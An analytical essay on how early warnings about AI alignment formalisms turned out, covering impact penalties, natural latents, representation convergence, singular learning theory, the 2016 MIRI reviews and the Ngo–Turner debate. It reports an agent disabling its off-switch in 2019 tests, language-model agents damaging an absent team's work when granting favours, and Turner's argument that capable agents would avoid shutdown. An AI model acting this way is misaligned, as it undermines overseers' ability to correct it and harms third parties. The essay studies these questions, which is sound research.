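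Researchers still used these ideas in 2025 and 2026, mostly for narrower purposes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline but penalises only negative changes, a choice that had led an agent to disable its off-switch in the 2019 tests. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require an observer who can see the state of the world. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP's penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusting the weight automatically.

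*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment closer to everyday use, in which language-model agents were asked for favours, some of which would damage an absent team's work. A penalty for harming the team reduced the rate of harm in those cases from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of all favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from doing less. Shah's worry about usefulness therefore applies, at least mildly, to real software. Automatic reports of errors caused by their earlier actions seemed to help the agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

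Other recent work still addresses irreversible actions but no longer seeks a universal formula. *POLAR* (2026) scores how far an agent can undo its calls to software tools. A call gets a full score if another call can exactly reverse it, a partial score if the agent can only compensate for it, and zero if it irreversibly uses something up. The scores depend on annotations describing each tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also deal with the actions of AI agents, and both cite relative reachability.

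This later history fits Shah's argument fairly well but doesn't prove it. The penalty for harming an absent team and POLAR's annotations both get results by giving the system some information about what matters. The programme's search for one value-free measure that would keep any agent safe had largely stalled by 2021. The programme was more successful at producing tests and definitions that engineers could adapt to particular systems.

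### Why a count of patches misleads

Counting patches in 2019 would have revealed little of this. New theories change often because their authors are still working out what they mean. The number of patches also depends on how hard people look for faults. Filan noted on AXRP that earlier writers on impact often just reasoned about what an agent would do in some scenario, whereas Krakovna and colleagues ran several variants through a set of tests. He had recently reread his own old analysis of how relative reachability would behave in one example and found that it was completely wrong. A measure that nobody has programmed may have no patches, but that is little evidence that it works.

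Counting patches also gives each one the same weight. Rollouts fixed one fault but soon caused another, while attainable utility included the earlier measure as a special case and raised a question that its inventor worked on for years. Le Verrier's two patches looked equally good when he proposed them, and astronomers needed telescope observations to tell them apart. A recent patch has often not been around long enough for anyone to fill in the column for what else it explained, so a blank there means less than it would after several years of work.

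## Asking what observation could count against the formalism

Astronomers could use telescopes to look for the two planets Le Verrier proposed to explain anomalies in observed orbits, but many alignment formalisms don't specify any observation that could test them. Critics treat the lack of an empirical test as a warning sign, while some theorists think that critics who ask for one misunderstand their work.

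### Can a theory of agents do without experiments?

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argued that agent theory can proceed without experiments, at least for now. Altair tries to prove theorems about agents in general, and an experiment has never seemed like the next step. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to test a theory would be far too dangerous. Altair thinks existing AI models can't be used instead because they don't display powerful agency.

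Altair also thinks researchers lack understanding rather than data. Scientists usually start with observations and look for the laws that explain them. AI researchers already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what will happen. Similarly, a mathematician can have all the axioms and still not know whether a conjecture is true.

Altair's main precedent is computability theory, which settles what any computer could and couldn't calculate. Alan Turing worked out much of it in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and Altair doubts that Turing needed experiments to do it. Archimedes probably couldn't have done the same, because he had no experience of computing machines to guide him. But Altair believes that people in Charles Babbage's time could have, and that today's researchers have seen enough of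 agents to be in a similar position.

Readers pointed out that Turing was trying to answer a question in pure logic, and that practical computers came later. Turing, Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel also had good evidence, without any experiment, that they had found the right concept, because their quite different definitions of what a procedure can compute turned out to describe the same functions. Attempts in agent foundations to define goal-directedness have not produced equivalent definitions.

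Altair's other precedents are cosmologists, who can't intervene in the early universe, and nuclear physicists, who got the first reactors and bombs mostly right on the first try. But both groups relied on many observations. Cosmologists measure old light, and the physicists had measured how uranium absorbs neutrons before they built a reactor.

The longest reply came from a reader who was a self-described outsider to AI safety. They pointed out that people and language models are already available as somewhat agent-like systems, and that anyone can query the models cheaply. They argued that if a theory of agents implies nothing about either, nobody has a reason to trust what it implies about the first powerful AI systems, which may be just as messy. The critic also thought that some data are missing, because people behave like the theory's agents in some respects but not others, and finding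 out which takes observation.

The same critic suspected that computation is unusually easy to formalize. Plenty of other ideas that seem just as clear, such as consciousness, have never had a definition that everyone accepts. Richard Ngo had made a similar point in an older exchange about planets. Another commenter had argued that astronomers who insisted on simple circles were wrong about the circles, but that their successors found the laws of planetary motion, while people who thought nature too messy for laws found nothing. Ngo replied that this attitude suits planets but would serve a sociologist badly in working out what makes people happy. (He has since moved much closer to Altair's side.)

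The critic still objected that people remember pure thought for its successes. Almost no pure mathematics finds a practical use, but nobody tells stories about the theories that never do.

A defender answered with a list of concepts that came largely from thinking:

- Galileo's instantaneous velocity and his principle of relativity
- Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity
- Leo Szilard's answer to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to break the second law of thermodynamics
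- Landauer's limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release
- Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would turn out to be an irregular crystal
- formal logic, information theory and Turing machines

The defender added that people forget most experiments too, and that a low success rate can be worth accepting when the successes are this valuable.

The list is good evidence that people can produce important concepts by thinking, but much weaker evidence that they can tell good concepts from bad ones that way, which was the critic's main point. Physicists measured the heat from erasing a bit about fifty years after Rolf Landauer proposed a lower limit on it, and biologists had to examine DNA to learn that Schrödinger was roughly right. Logic and Turing machines are better examples for the defender, because their value never depended on such measurements.

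Altair then narrowed the claim, saying that research without experiments can still have contact with reality, and reported constantly checking whether assumptions match it. The theory is supposed to eventually make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. But after a little over three years of work, Altair didn't yet have a theory that made strong claims, so there was nothing to check, and thought it might take a few more years.

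This position is more reasonable than the one the critic attacked, but it needs a limit. "Not yet" is a fair answer after three years but a poor one after thirty, and Altair did not say when it would stop being acceptable.

Another theorist in the discussion did offer a prediction, based on Solomonoff induction. This is an idealized method that predicts data by considering every program that could have produced it and giving more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly. The theorist had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at continuing data generated by such random programs, and reported that they apparently are. The theorist called the evidence loose, and anyone who thinks of language models as good general pattern-finders would have predicted much the same. Still, the example shows that researchers can connect even a very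 idealized theory to existing systems.

### Four reasons a test may be missing

"There is no empirical test" can describe very different situations. To tell them apart, you can ask what observation would make you drop or narrow the claim, and whether anyone has looked for it.

| The theorist's answer | Situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing, because I'm not claiming anything definite yet" | No test yet | Altair's work in 2025 |
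| "Something about a system that nobody has built" | No test possible now | Whether a system far more capable than people can trust a successor it designs |
| "This result, but nobody has looked for it" | Tests available but not run | The claim that learners converge on shared concepts, for several years after 2020 |
| "This result, and somebody found it, but it doesn't count" | Failures explained away | The same claim, if its defenders dismiss every exception |

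When a theorist has no definite claim, it helps to ask what the finished theory is supposed to rule out. A theorist who can answer knows what the work is aiming for, even if the theorems are years away. Without an answer, the mathematics may still be interesting, but other people have no reason to expect it to apply to AI.

A claim about hypothetical systems often has consequences for existing ones. If a theorem applies to every agent that meets certain conditions, an existing program may meet them, perhaps only in a simple game, and so provide a test. If no existing system comes close, a proof and a careful translation are the best evidence available, but the lack of a test still limits how confident anyone should be.

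Tests that people could run but don't are more worrying, especially when they would take little effort. There can be an innocent reason for not running them, since an experiment that measures the wrong thing misleads people, but that reason becomes less convincing with each year that passes without a test.

Explaining away a failure is the most serious of these, unless the explanation leads to a new prediction that could also fail, as Le Verrier's did.

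### A theorem about shared concepts

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* has been in several of these situations. John Wentworth proposed that a wide range of learning systems in the same world will arrive at much the same high-level concepts. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he presented the hypothesis as part of his plan for understanding agency. If it is true, an advanced AI system would probably have concepts of a tree or a person similar to ours, and researchers would have a better chance of reading its internals or directing it toward what people care about.

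The intuition behind it is that some information is available in many places. A person can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of the metal. The exact motion of one atom leaves no usable trace elsewhere in the gear, so few learners would track it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned this into a theorem about two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them differently. Suppose a machine prints raffle tickets in pairs. Both tickets in a pair are red or both are blue, with equal probability, and each has its own random number. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a *natural latent* of the two tickets if it meets two conditions:

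- **Mediation:** once someone knows the variable, neither ticket provides any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either ticket alone is enough to work out the variable.

The colour of the pair meets both conditions. The colour together with the first ticket's number fails the redundancy condition, because the second ticket doesn't reveal that number.

Under the theorem, if Alice's concept is a natural latent, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's, whatever concept he uses, as long as his also meets the mediation condition. For two observations the proof is short:

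1. Alice can work out the colour from the first ticket.
2. Once Bob knows the value of his own concept, the second ticket tells him nothing more about the first, and so nothing more about its colour.
3. But the second ticket is enough to determine the colour.
4. Bob's concept must therefore already determine the colour.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that no other kind of concept has this guarantee. Bob's concept could be the whole first ticket or the whole second ticket. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's concept must be a function of each ticket alone, which is the redundancy condition.

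The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats the process. The second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The general theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

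The guarantee weakens quickly as the match gets worse. Suppose the ticket machine mistakenly prints different colours in one pair out of ten. If Alice's concept is the colour of the first ticket and Bob's is the colour of the second, they will disagree about those pairs, and knowing Bob's concept leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, out of an original one bit.

### What the critics found in 2023

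Wentworth's earlier mathematics was harder to apply. His *telephone theorem* concerns messages passed through a long chain of intermediaries, as in the children's game. Each step can lose information about the original message but can't add any, so the amount that survives eventually levels off. The theorem describes the information that survives after infinitely many steps.

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of this work, with formal proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had only sketched. They objected that useful concepts depend on information available at finite distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but can't be detected from another galaxy. Information that survives over unlimited distances is therefore a poor model of the concepts people use.

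Nate Soares had the same complaint about a related theorem. He had once hoped to develop a similar theory himself, so he questioned Wentworth at length about how the theorem applied to an everyday concept such as "window". The theorem turned out to need infinitely many variables, but there are only finitely many windows. Soares didn't doubt that the theorem was true, but he couldn't get a version that gave useful results for finite cases.

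Soares found another gap in a theorem that was supposed to explain why large systems have simple summaries. The theorem assumes that a short summary of the observations exists, then derives its mathematical form. Soares thought the summary's existence was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a very big gap and that he had not been paying enough attention to it.

Chan and his co-authors also showed that the definitions depend on how someone divides up the world. Suppose two particles on a line are either both to the left of a post or both to the right, and are otherwise placed at random. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side counts as redundant information. A physicist could also describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. The distance has the same distribution on both sides of the post, so knowing it doesn't help determine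 the side, and the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that the universe has a preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them. Jenner wasn't convinced, since physicists often use midpoints.

The 2025 theorem answers the objection about infinity, because it needs only two observations and tolerates errors, but it does not answer the other objections. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into observations, and they acknowledge that many sets of observations have no natural latent at all. They also assume that the two agents give those observations the same probabilities, but an AI system that predicts the observations much better than people do would give them different probabilities. And if Alice's concept is a function of Bob's, the theorem does not ensure that anyone can compute the function. Hash functions caused the same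 problem for mutual information.

The 2023 reviewers were also worried about the lack of experiments. Wentworth considered the hypothesis mostly empirical and had developed the theory to test it. In April, September and December of 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running tests soon. By 2023, he had run only some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. In 2022, he had written that theory moving faster than expected while practice moved slower could be a sign of theory "coming decoupled from reality", though he wasn't too worried yet.

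His defence was that he already had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that for the details he was still working out, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. That is a sensible reason to delay a particular experiment, but a less convincing one for running hardly any in three years, because a theorist can also learn from a failed measurement which details matter.

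Some readers couldn't tell what would count as a failure of the hypothesis. One noticed that whenever two systems didn't share a concept, a defender could answer that the hypothesis is only about "most" systems. Another, told that such pairs were no evidence against it, asked what would be. Until somebody specifies which systems and concepts the hypothesis covers, a defender can explain away any exception.

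### Tests on trained networks

Other researchers have since tested convergence, mostly without using Wentworth's theory. One small, clear case is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. In 2023, Chan and two colleagues studied a related family of tasks and found that networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same design and data. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looked at whole networks instead of their parts. It found that networks with different designs all used an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 23 is the only number from 0 to 34 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7.

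Whether the networks converged therefore depends on how detailed the description is. A supporter can usually make two successful networks look alike by describing them abstractly enough, even if all the description says is "they both add correctly". A fair test has to fix the level of detail in advance.

The larger tests concern the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its *representation*. Huh and colleagues found that the representations of vision and language networks become more alike as the models become more capable, and they suggested that all these representations are approaching one shared model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge in practice.

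Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two faults in the usual way of measuring how similar networks are. One is that networks can score higher by chance when they use more numbers to represent each input. Suppose a researcher compares two unrelated networks that produce pure noise, using 1,000 inputs and linear centered kernel alignment, a common measure that runs from 0 to 1. The expected score is about 0.09 with 100 numbers per input, 0.5 with 1,000, and 0.8 with 4,000. Larger networks would therefore appear to converge even if they had nothing in common.

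The other fault comes from comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reporting the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons. If these were independent, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one reached a score that occurs by luck only 1% of the time. Real layers resemble each other, so the effect is smaller, but it still favours deeper networks.

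To correct both faults, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled which caption went with which picture, found the best match between layers again, and repeated this many times to see what scores chance alone would produce. They then set a threshold near the top of these chance scores, counted any raw score below it as zero, and rescaled the rest so that a perfect match still scored 1. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

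After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed on which inputs were neighbours. If a vision network places pictures of a dog and a wolf near each other, a language network tends to do the same with their captions. Chance matters much less here, because two unrelated networks that each pick the 10 nearest neighbours out of 1,000 inputs will agree on only about 1% of them. The networks did not agree on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore replaced the original hypothesis with a narrower one, that networks converge on which things are close to which.

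You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion within months in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They pointed out that the earlier comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on distances or similar quantities. They separated the two with a global measure that takes the shortest set of links connecting all the inputs and counts how many of those links two networks share. They found that networks agree on these links too, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction, and that more capable models generally agree more. Agreement fell at both scales when they also required the distances to match.

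Both parts of this result need careful interpretation. An input's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the shortest connecting set, so at least half of the "global" links are local. The distance requirement can also be very strict. If two networks' distances for a link differ by 1%, the link keeps 99% of its weight at the most tolerant setting You and colleagues highlight, 37% at the middle one and practically nothing at the strictest. Hardly anyone who believes in shared concepts would expect distances to match to a hundredth of a percent.

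Supporters of convergence have therefore had to give up some of their claims rather than merely explain the failure away. Gröger and colleagues stated a narrower hypothesis that could also fail, and You and colleagues found a way to challenge it. The question is still open. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the extent of convergence as unclear and looks for a theory that would explain it.

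None of these experiments tests the theorem about natural latents, because nobody checked whether the shared structure meets the mediation and redundancy conditions. The networks might agree because they learned from similar data with similar objectives, which is how other researchers have explained it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also does not establish what training will produce. They suggest, as an intuition, that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents.

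In a better test, researchers would first find one variable in the data that nearly meets both conditions and another that is just as useful for prediction but doesn't. They would then check whether independently trained networks represent the first more consistently. If the networks didn't, the theorem would still be true, but researchers would have much less reason to think it explains the concepts AI systems learn.

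### A theory with something to measure

*Singular learning theory* has had the opposite history. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. Its central quantity, the *learning coefficient* λ, describes how much room there is around a solution. As ε approaches zero, the volume of settings whose error is within ε of the best shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

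For a model with one parameter w and error w², the region where the error is below ε has width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With error w⁴, the error is flatter near its minimum, and λ is 1/4. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first region becomes ten times narrower and the second about three times narrower. Solutions with a low λ are simpler in the sense that their parameters need less precise settings.

For a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule on n examples, the theory gives each solution an approximate cost:

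cost = n × (average error) + λ × log n

The learner favours the solution with the lowest combined penalty for error and complexity. Suppose a crude solution has an average error 0.01 higher than a refined one, but a learning coefficient 5 lower. The learner favours the crude solution until it has seen about 4,200 examples, then switches to the refined one. The theory therefore predicts that learning can happen in distinct stages.

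Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, criticised the theory in 2023 for failing to explain why neural networks *generalize*, meaning why they do well on examples they haven't seen. The formula identifies which solutions a learner will favour, but a full explanation also has to show why the solutions that are simple for neural networks suit real problems. Somebody could design a model in which a useless rule has the most room around it, and the theory would correctly predict that the learner favours that rule.

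Researchers have since estimated the coefficient in language models by making small random changes to a trained network's parameters and recording how quickly the error rises. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues tracked the estimate while training a small language model with about 3 million parameters. Changes in the estimate divided training into stages, which matched changes in what the model could do. It learned common pairs of words, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. In 2025, Einar Urdshals and colleagues found that the estimate was closely related to how far the larger Pythia language models could be compressed.

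These results could have come out differently. The estimate might have been too noisy to use, or unrelated to anything the models learned. The results are also evidence that the mathematics applies to real networks. This isn't obvious, because the theorems are about Bayesian learners and engineers train networks by gradient descent.

Supporters hope that tracking changes in a model this way will let researchers notice when it acquires a dangerous ability or goal, and perhaps prevent it, but the existing measurements don't test this. Word pairs and repeated patterns are harmless, and researchers already knew from other methods that language models learn them. A relevant experiment would give researchers several models that behave equally well in training, some of which misbehave in new situations, and ask them to pick out the bad ones from the measurements alone. The existing measurements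 don't answer Skalse's objection either, because a more accurate estimate of what a network favours doesn't explain why that preference is a good one.

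## How early warnings about alignment formalisms turned out

Warning signs are easy to spot once everyone knows a formalism has failed, so testing whether they give advance notice requires judgements that people wrote down before they knew the outcome. Alignment research has few of these, but three cases are detailed enough to check: the reviews of MIRI's papers that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2016, Richard Ngo's criticism of Alexander Turner's work on optimal policies, and a sceptical essay that Ngo wrote in 2018 and has largely taken back.

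### Twelve reviewers

In 2016, while deciding on a grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts to assess some of MIRI's recent papers. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, three for each paper. The outside experts judged how sound, new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Only the advisers judged whether such work would reduce the risks from AI. An outside expert could therefore praise a paper without implying that it would make any AI system safer.

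One paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar concerned the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a proof-based system has in trusting a successor that uses the same logic. An adviser illustrated the problem with an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite one particular file, so each version has to check the next before installing it. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software for the proof assistant HOL that proves the principles needed for such checks. The software covers any chosen number of updates, assuming that enough extremely large infinite sets exist.

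Both advisers who reviewed this paper doubted that real AI systems would ever have the problem. One expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners "which use logic when useful" but don't fundamentally work by proving theorems. The other thought developers would probably have to train systems to reason well, and that the reliability of those systems would be "ultimately an empirical question". Their argument that the problem existed only inside the model depended on a forecast of how future AI systems would work.

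The outside expert was much more favourable, calling the results an important milestone and estimating that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. But the expert also pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program, and that it might fail at a larger scale in ways that were hard to predict.

Ten years later, the advisers' description of AI is accurate. The leading systems of late 2026 are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text and then improve with reinforcement learning. These systems can write formal proofs for a proof assistant to check, but they don't choose their actions by searching for proofs that the actions are safe. Developers assess their reliability mainly by testing and monitoring them.

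This success is less impressive than it seems, because MIRI had made the same forecast. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares wrote that practical advanced AI systems would "almost certainly not be logic-based". He used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". He also agreed with the advisers that, by default, people probably wouldn't understand in a principled way how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned.

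Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align AI systems without understanding their reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The advisers look right about the second question so far, since no better-understood design has replaced deep learning. The first question is still open. Current systems are useful even though nobody understands their reasoning in the way Soares wanted, but he was worried about systems smarter than people.

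One adviser had also distinguished the narrow problem from a broader one. The adviser wrote that AI systems would have to help build new AI systems, which would involve some tricky reasoning, but that this paper was not a productive step toward handling it. The broader problem has become more practical as AI systems do more of AI development. Developers currently deal with it through tests, as the adviser expected, and nobody knows whether tests will be enough.

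The favourable review has not proved especially accurate. Its author expected follow-on work to improve people's understanding of systems that reason about code much like their own. By September 2016, Soares was reporting that progress was slow because HOL itself needed more development first. The technique has not become a standard tool in AI safety, although the reviewer had warned that the project was high-risk.

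### A false alarm about logical uncertainty

The other two papers were about *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about something you could work out from what you already know if you had enough time. For example, classical probability theory requires the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7 to have a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because the answer is fixed. But nobody can calculate that digit, so a sensible person would say the probability is about 1/10.

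*Inductive Coherence* described a method whose probabilities respect logical relationships. For example, the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* described a method that learns from patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π, it considers an unseen digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3. The simplest ways of achieving these two goals didn't work together.

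Most of the reviewers were unimpressed. One outside expert noted that the coherence algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially, and suspected that someone who stopped it early could never tell how close the answer was to its final value. An adviser objected that the guarantee covered only what the method would conclude eventually, so in the meantime it could assign certainty to something it hadn't proved. A reviewer of the delays paper found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the original question arose from a lack of it. Another thought that any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, and didn't believe they would lead to significant future work.

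Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own. He replied that earlier theories of ideal reasoning couldn't be computed at all, so even a hopelessly slow algorithm was progress, and that the conflict between the two methods was the interesting part. One adviser had also singled out this conflict and, though not optimistic, could imagine it "panning out".

Within months, MIRI's attempts to combine the two methods led to *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in September 2016. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. Its central requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

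This one requirement produces both of the properties that had been hard to combine. Suppose the market keeps charging $0.20 for "this digit of π is 7", although only about a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader who sells one share per digit receives 20 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, and is about $100 ahead after 1,000 digits. Or suppose the prices of "this digit is even" and "this digit is odd" add up to $1.10. A trader who sells one share of each gains 10 cents whatever the digit is. A market that meets the requirement must eventually correct both mistakes.

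The forecast that the delays paper would lead to nothing significant was therefore a false alarm, and an unusually clear one because it was disproved in less than a year. But the reviewers' complaints about practicality also apply to logical induction, which is far too slow to run on realistic problems and isn't used by the developers of today's leading systems. The fact that nobody could run the algorithm was a poor predictor of whether the research would produce better theory, though so far it has correctly indicated that the research wouldn't help anyone build AI.

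The sceptics' own suggestions have had mixed results. One adviser's example of good research was double Q-learning, which corrects the tendency of Q-learning, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, to overestimate the value of actions. By 2016 double Q-learning had improved real systems, unlike MIRI's papers. But the leading systems of 2026 grew out of language modelling, and Q-learning plays little part in their development.

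### What Soares expected the reviewers to say

Before the reviews came in, Open Philanthropy's Nick Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave probabilities that an outside expert would consider each paper bad, "meh" or good. The experts didn't use these labels, so the last column of the table is a rough classification of their reviews.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the outside experts wrote |
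|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | One good review |
| Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two "meh" reviews |
| Delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two bad reviews |

On this classification, Soares gave the five results probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.35, which multiply to a score of about 0.0044. That is barely better than the 0.0041 he would have scored by giving each label a one-third chance every time. If the harsher review of the coherence paper counts as bad, his score falls to about 0.0015. Five reviews are too few to judge anyone's forecasting, but there is no sign here that he had unusual insight into how outsiders would rate the work.

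Soares's written predictions were more accurate. He expected reviewers of the coherence paper to accept the mathematics but not quite understand what problem it was meant to solve, and they wrote roughly that. He also predicted that reviewers would complain that the delays paper ignored standard simplifications from its field, and two did. He had explained in advance why he thought those simplifications would change the problem.

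Soares had written that he would be "quite surprised" if the reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one outside expert found several problems in the main proof of the delays paper. The expert concluded that the paper's results could not be confirmed as they stood, though they could probably be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. These errors had little to do with whether the formalism described anything real, but they do suggest that a research group working outside the usual academic channels can miss ordinary mistakes as well as conceptual ones.

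MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also gave a warning sign when he wrote down his expectations before the reviews. He thought that where a MIRI solution looked hard, its researchers were still "flailing around". He expected that methods people could eventually use in a safe AI system would probably have a simple core, explainable in about three paragraphs. Logical induction meets this standard fairly well, since its proofs are long but the idea about traders is short. So far, that hasn't been enough to make it useful to AI developers.

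### Dewey's 10%

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of MIRI's research in 2017. He estimated that if work on agent foundations reached a high level of maturity, it would have about a 10% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI systems. He started from about 20% for a world with little other alignment research, then halved it because he expected other approaches to leave less for agent foundations to do.

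Dewey's main reason was that he knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system's reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. The closest attempt was AIXI, an idealized agent that combines Solomonoff induction with unlimited planning, and it didn't seem to apply to real systems either. He said that new attempts of this kind were most likely to raise his estimate.

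He also noticed that few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic about the work, though he knew this was an imperfect sign. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory research was good philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up, and he blamed that on social dynamics and poor communication. He doubted that the same explanation applied to the AI researchers, because the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and thoughtfully.

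Soares replied that AIXI was a weak test because it mostly combined ideas the field already had. He preferred the precedents of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose basic theory people do use. To explain why he cared about getting the foundations right early, he gave the example of the C programming language. In the early 1970s, its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and this seemingly small decision was still causing security flaws decades later.

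Dewey was about 75% confident that research on training AI systems to reason as people do, using human demonstrations and feedback, was more promising than MIRI's research. One reader worried that this approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it.

This forecast has held up fairly well. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner called reinforcement learning methods the best tools people had for aligning AI, and wrote that GPT-4 as we know it wouldn't exist without training on human feedback. But Dewey wanted people to endorse the *steps* of a system's reasoning. Developers now also train models heavily on whether the final answer is right, for example whether a program passes its tests, and this training shapes the steps much less directly.

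The 10% forecast may never be scored, because its condition has not been met. MIRI announced new research directions in 2018 and reported at the end of 2020 that they had largely failed. In 2024, it made policy and public communication its priorities, and its agent foundations team left. Research has continued elsewhere. In 2025, Alex Altair was still working toward a first definite claim, Abram Demski and colleagues were proving early results about trust between an agent and its successor, and John Wentworth and David Lorell had their theorem about shared concepts. None of this work has yet produced a mature theory that a developer could try to apply.

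Even a clear failure would be weak evidence about Dewey's judgement. Dewey put the chance of failure at 90%. If a supporter of MIRI had put it at 50%, failure would favour Dewey's estimate by less than two to one.

Dewey still thought that a 10% chance on a neglected problem justified supporting MIRI at roughly its existing size. Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave it a larger grant, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction.

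### Ngo's warning about optimal policies

Around 2020, between the first and final versions of Turner's power-seeking theorems, Ngo told him in an online exchange that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Ngo's objection was that the theorems described perfect optimisers and did not carry over to the trained neural networks people wanted to apply them to.

Ngo asked what the optimal policy would be for a human whose only goal was reproductive success. It would probably involve being born with an enormous amount of knowledge, so we learn nothing from it about how people behave. He also knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but he was confident that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, wouldn't take over the world.

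One of Turner's two replies was that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so it is worth knowing whether a design is safe under that policy. He admitted that the proofs he had in mind covered only algorithms that store a separate entry for every situation, and that nobody uses those for serious tasks. Ngo answered that hardly any such proofs hold for neural networks, and that everyone would choose an algorithm that works over one that comes with a proof.

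Turner's other reply was that theorists have to start somewhere, as a physicist might first treat a cow as a sphere and add the legs later. Ngo thought that some simplifications leave the theorist studying something else entirely. In his version of the example, the physicist can make the cow spherical only by making it infinitely heavy, and then reports that it reaches the bottom of the hill because the hill has fallen into the cow. He wrote that an optimal policy is a "cheat sheet" with the right answer for every situation, which resembles skill at a task only in very simple cases.

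Turner then tried an argument that did not assume perfect optimisation. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if most goals are easier for an agent to achieve while it is switched on, a sufficiently capable agent should notice this and avoid shutdown. Ngo replied that reward shapes a system during training, but the trained system pursues whatever it has learned to pursue, so a reward function is not the same thing as a goal. Perhaps neural networks easily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan toward outcomes, in which case the theorems would describe agents that training seldom produces.

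Turner remained "highly skeptical" that an idealized theory could make anyone *worse* at thinking about real agents. He was still presenting the theorems on AXRP in September 2021, and he and his colleagues published the final version at a leading machine learning conference that year.

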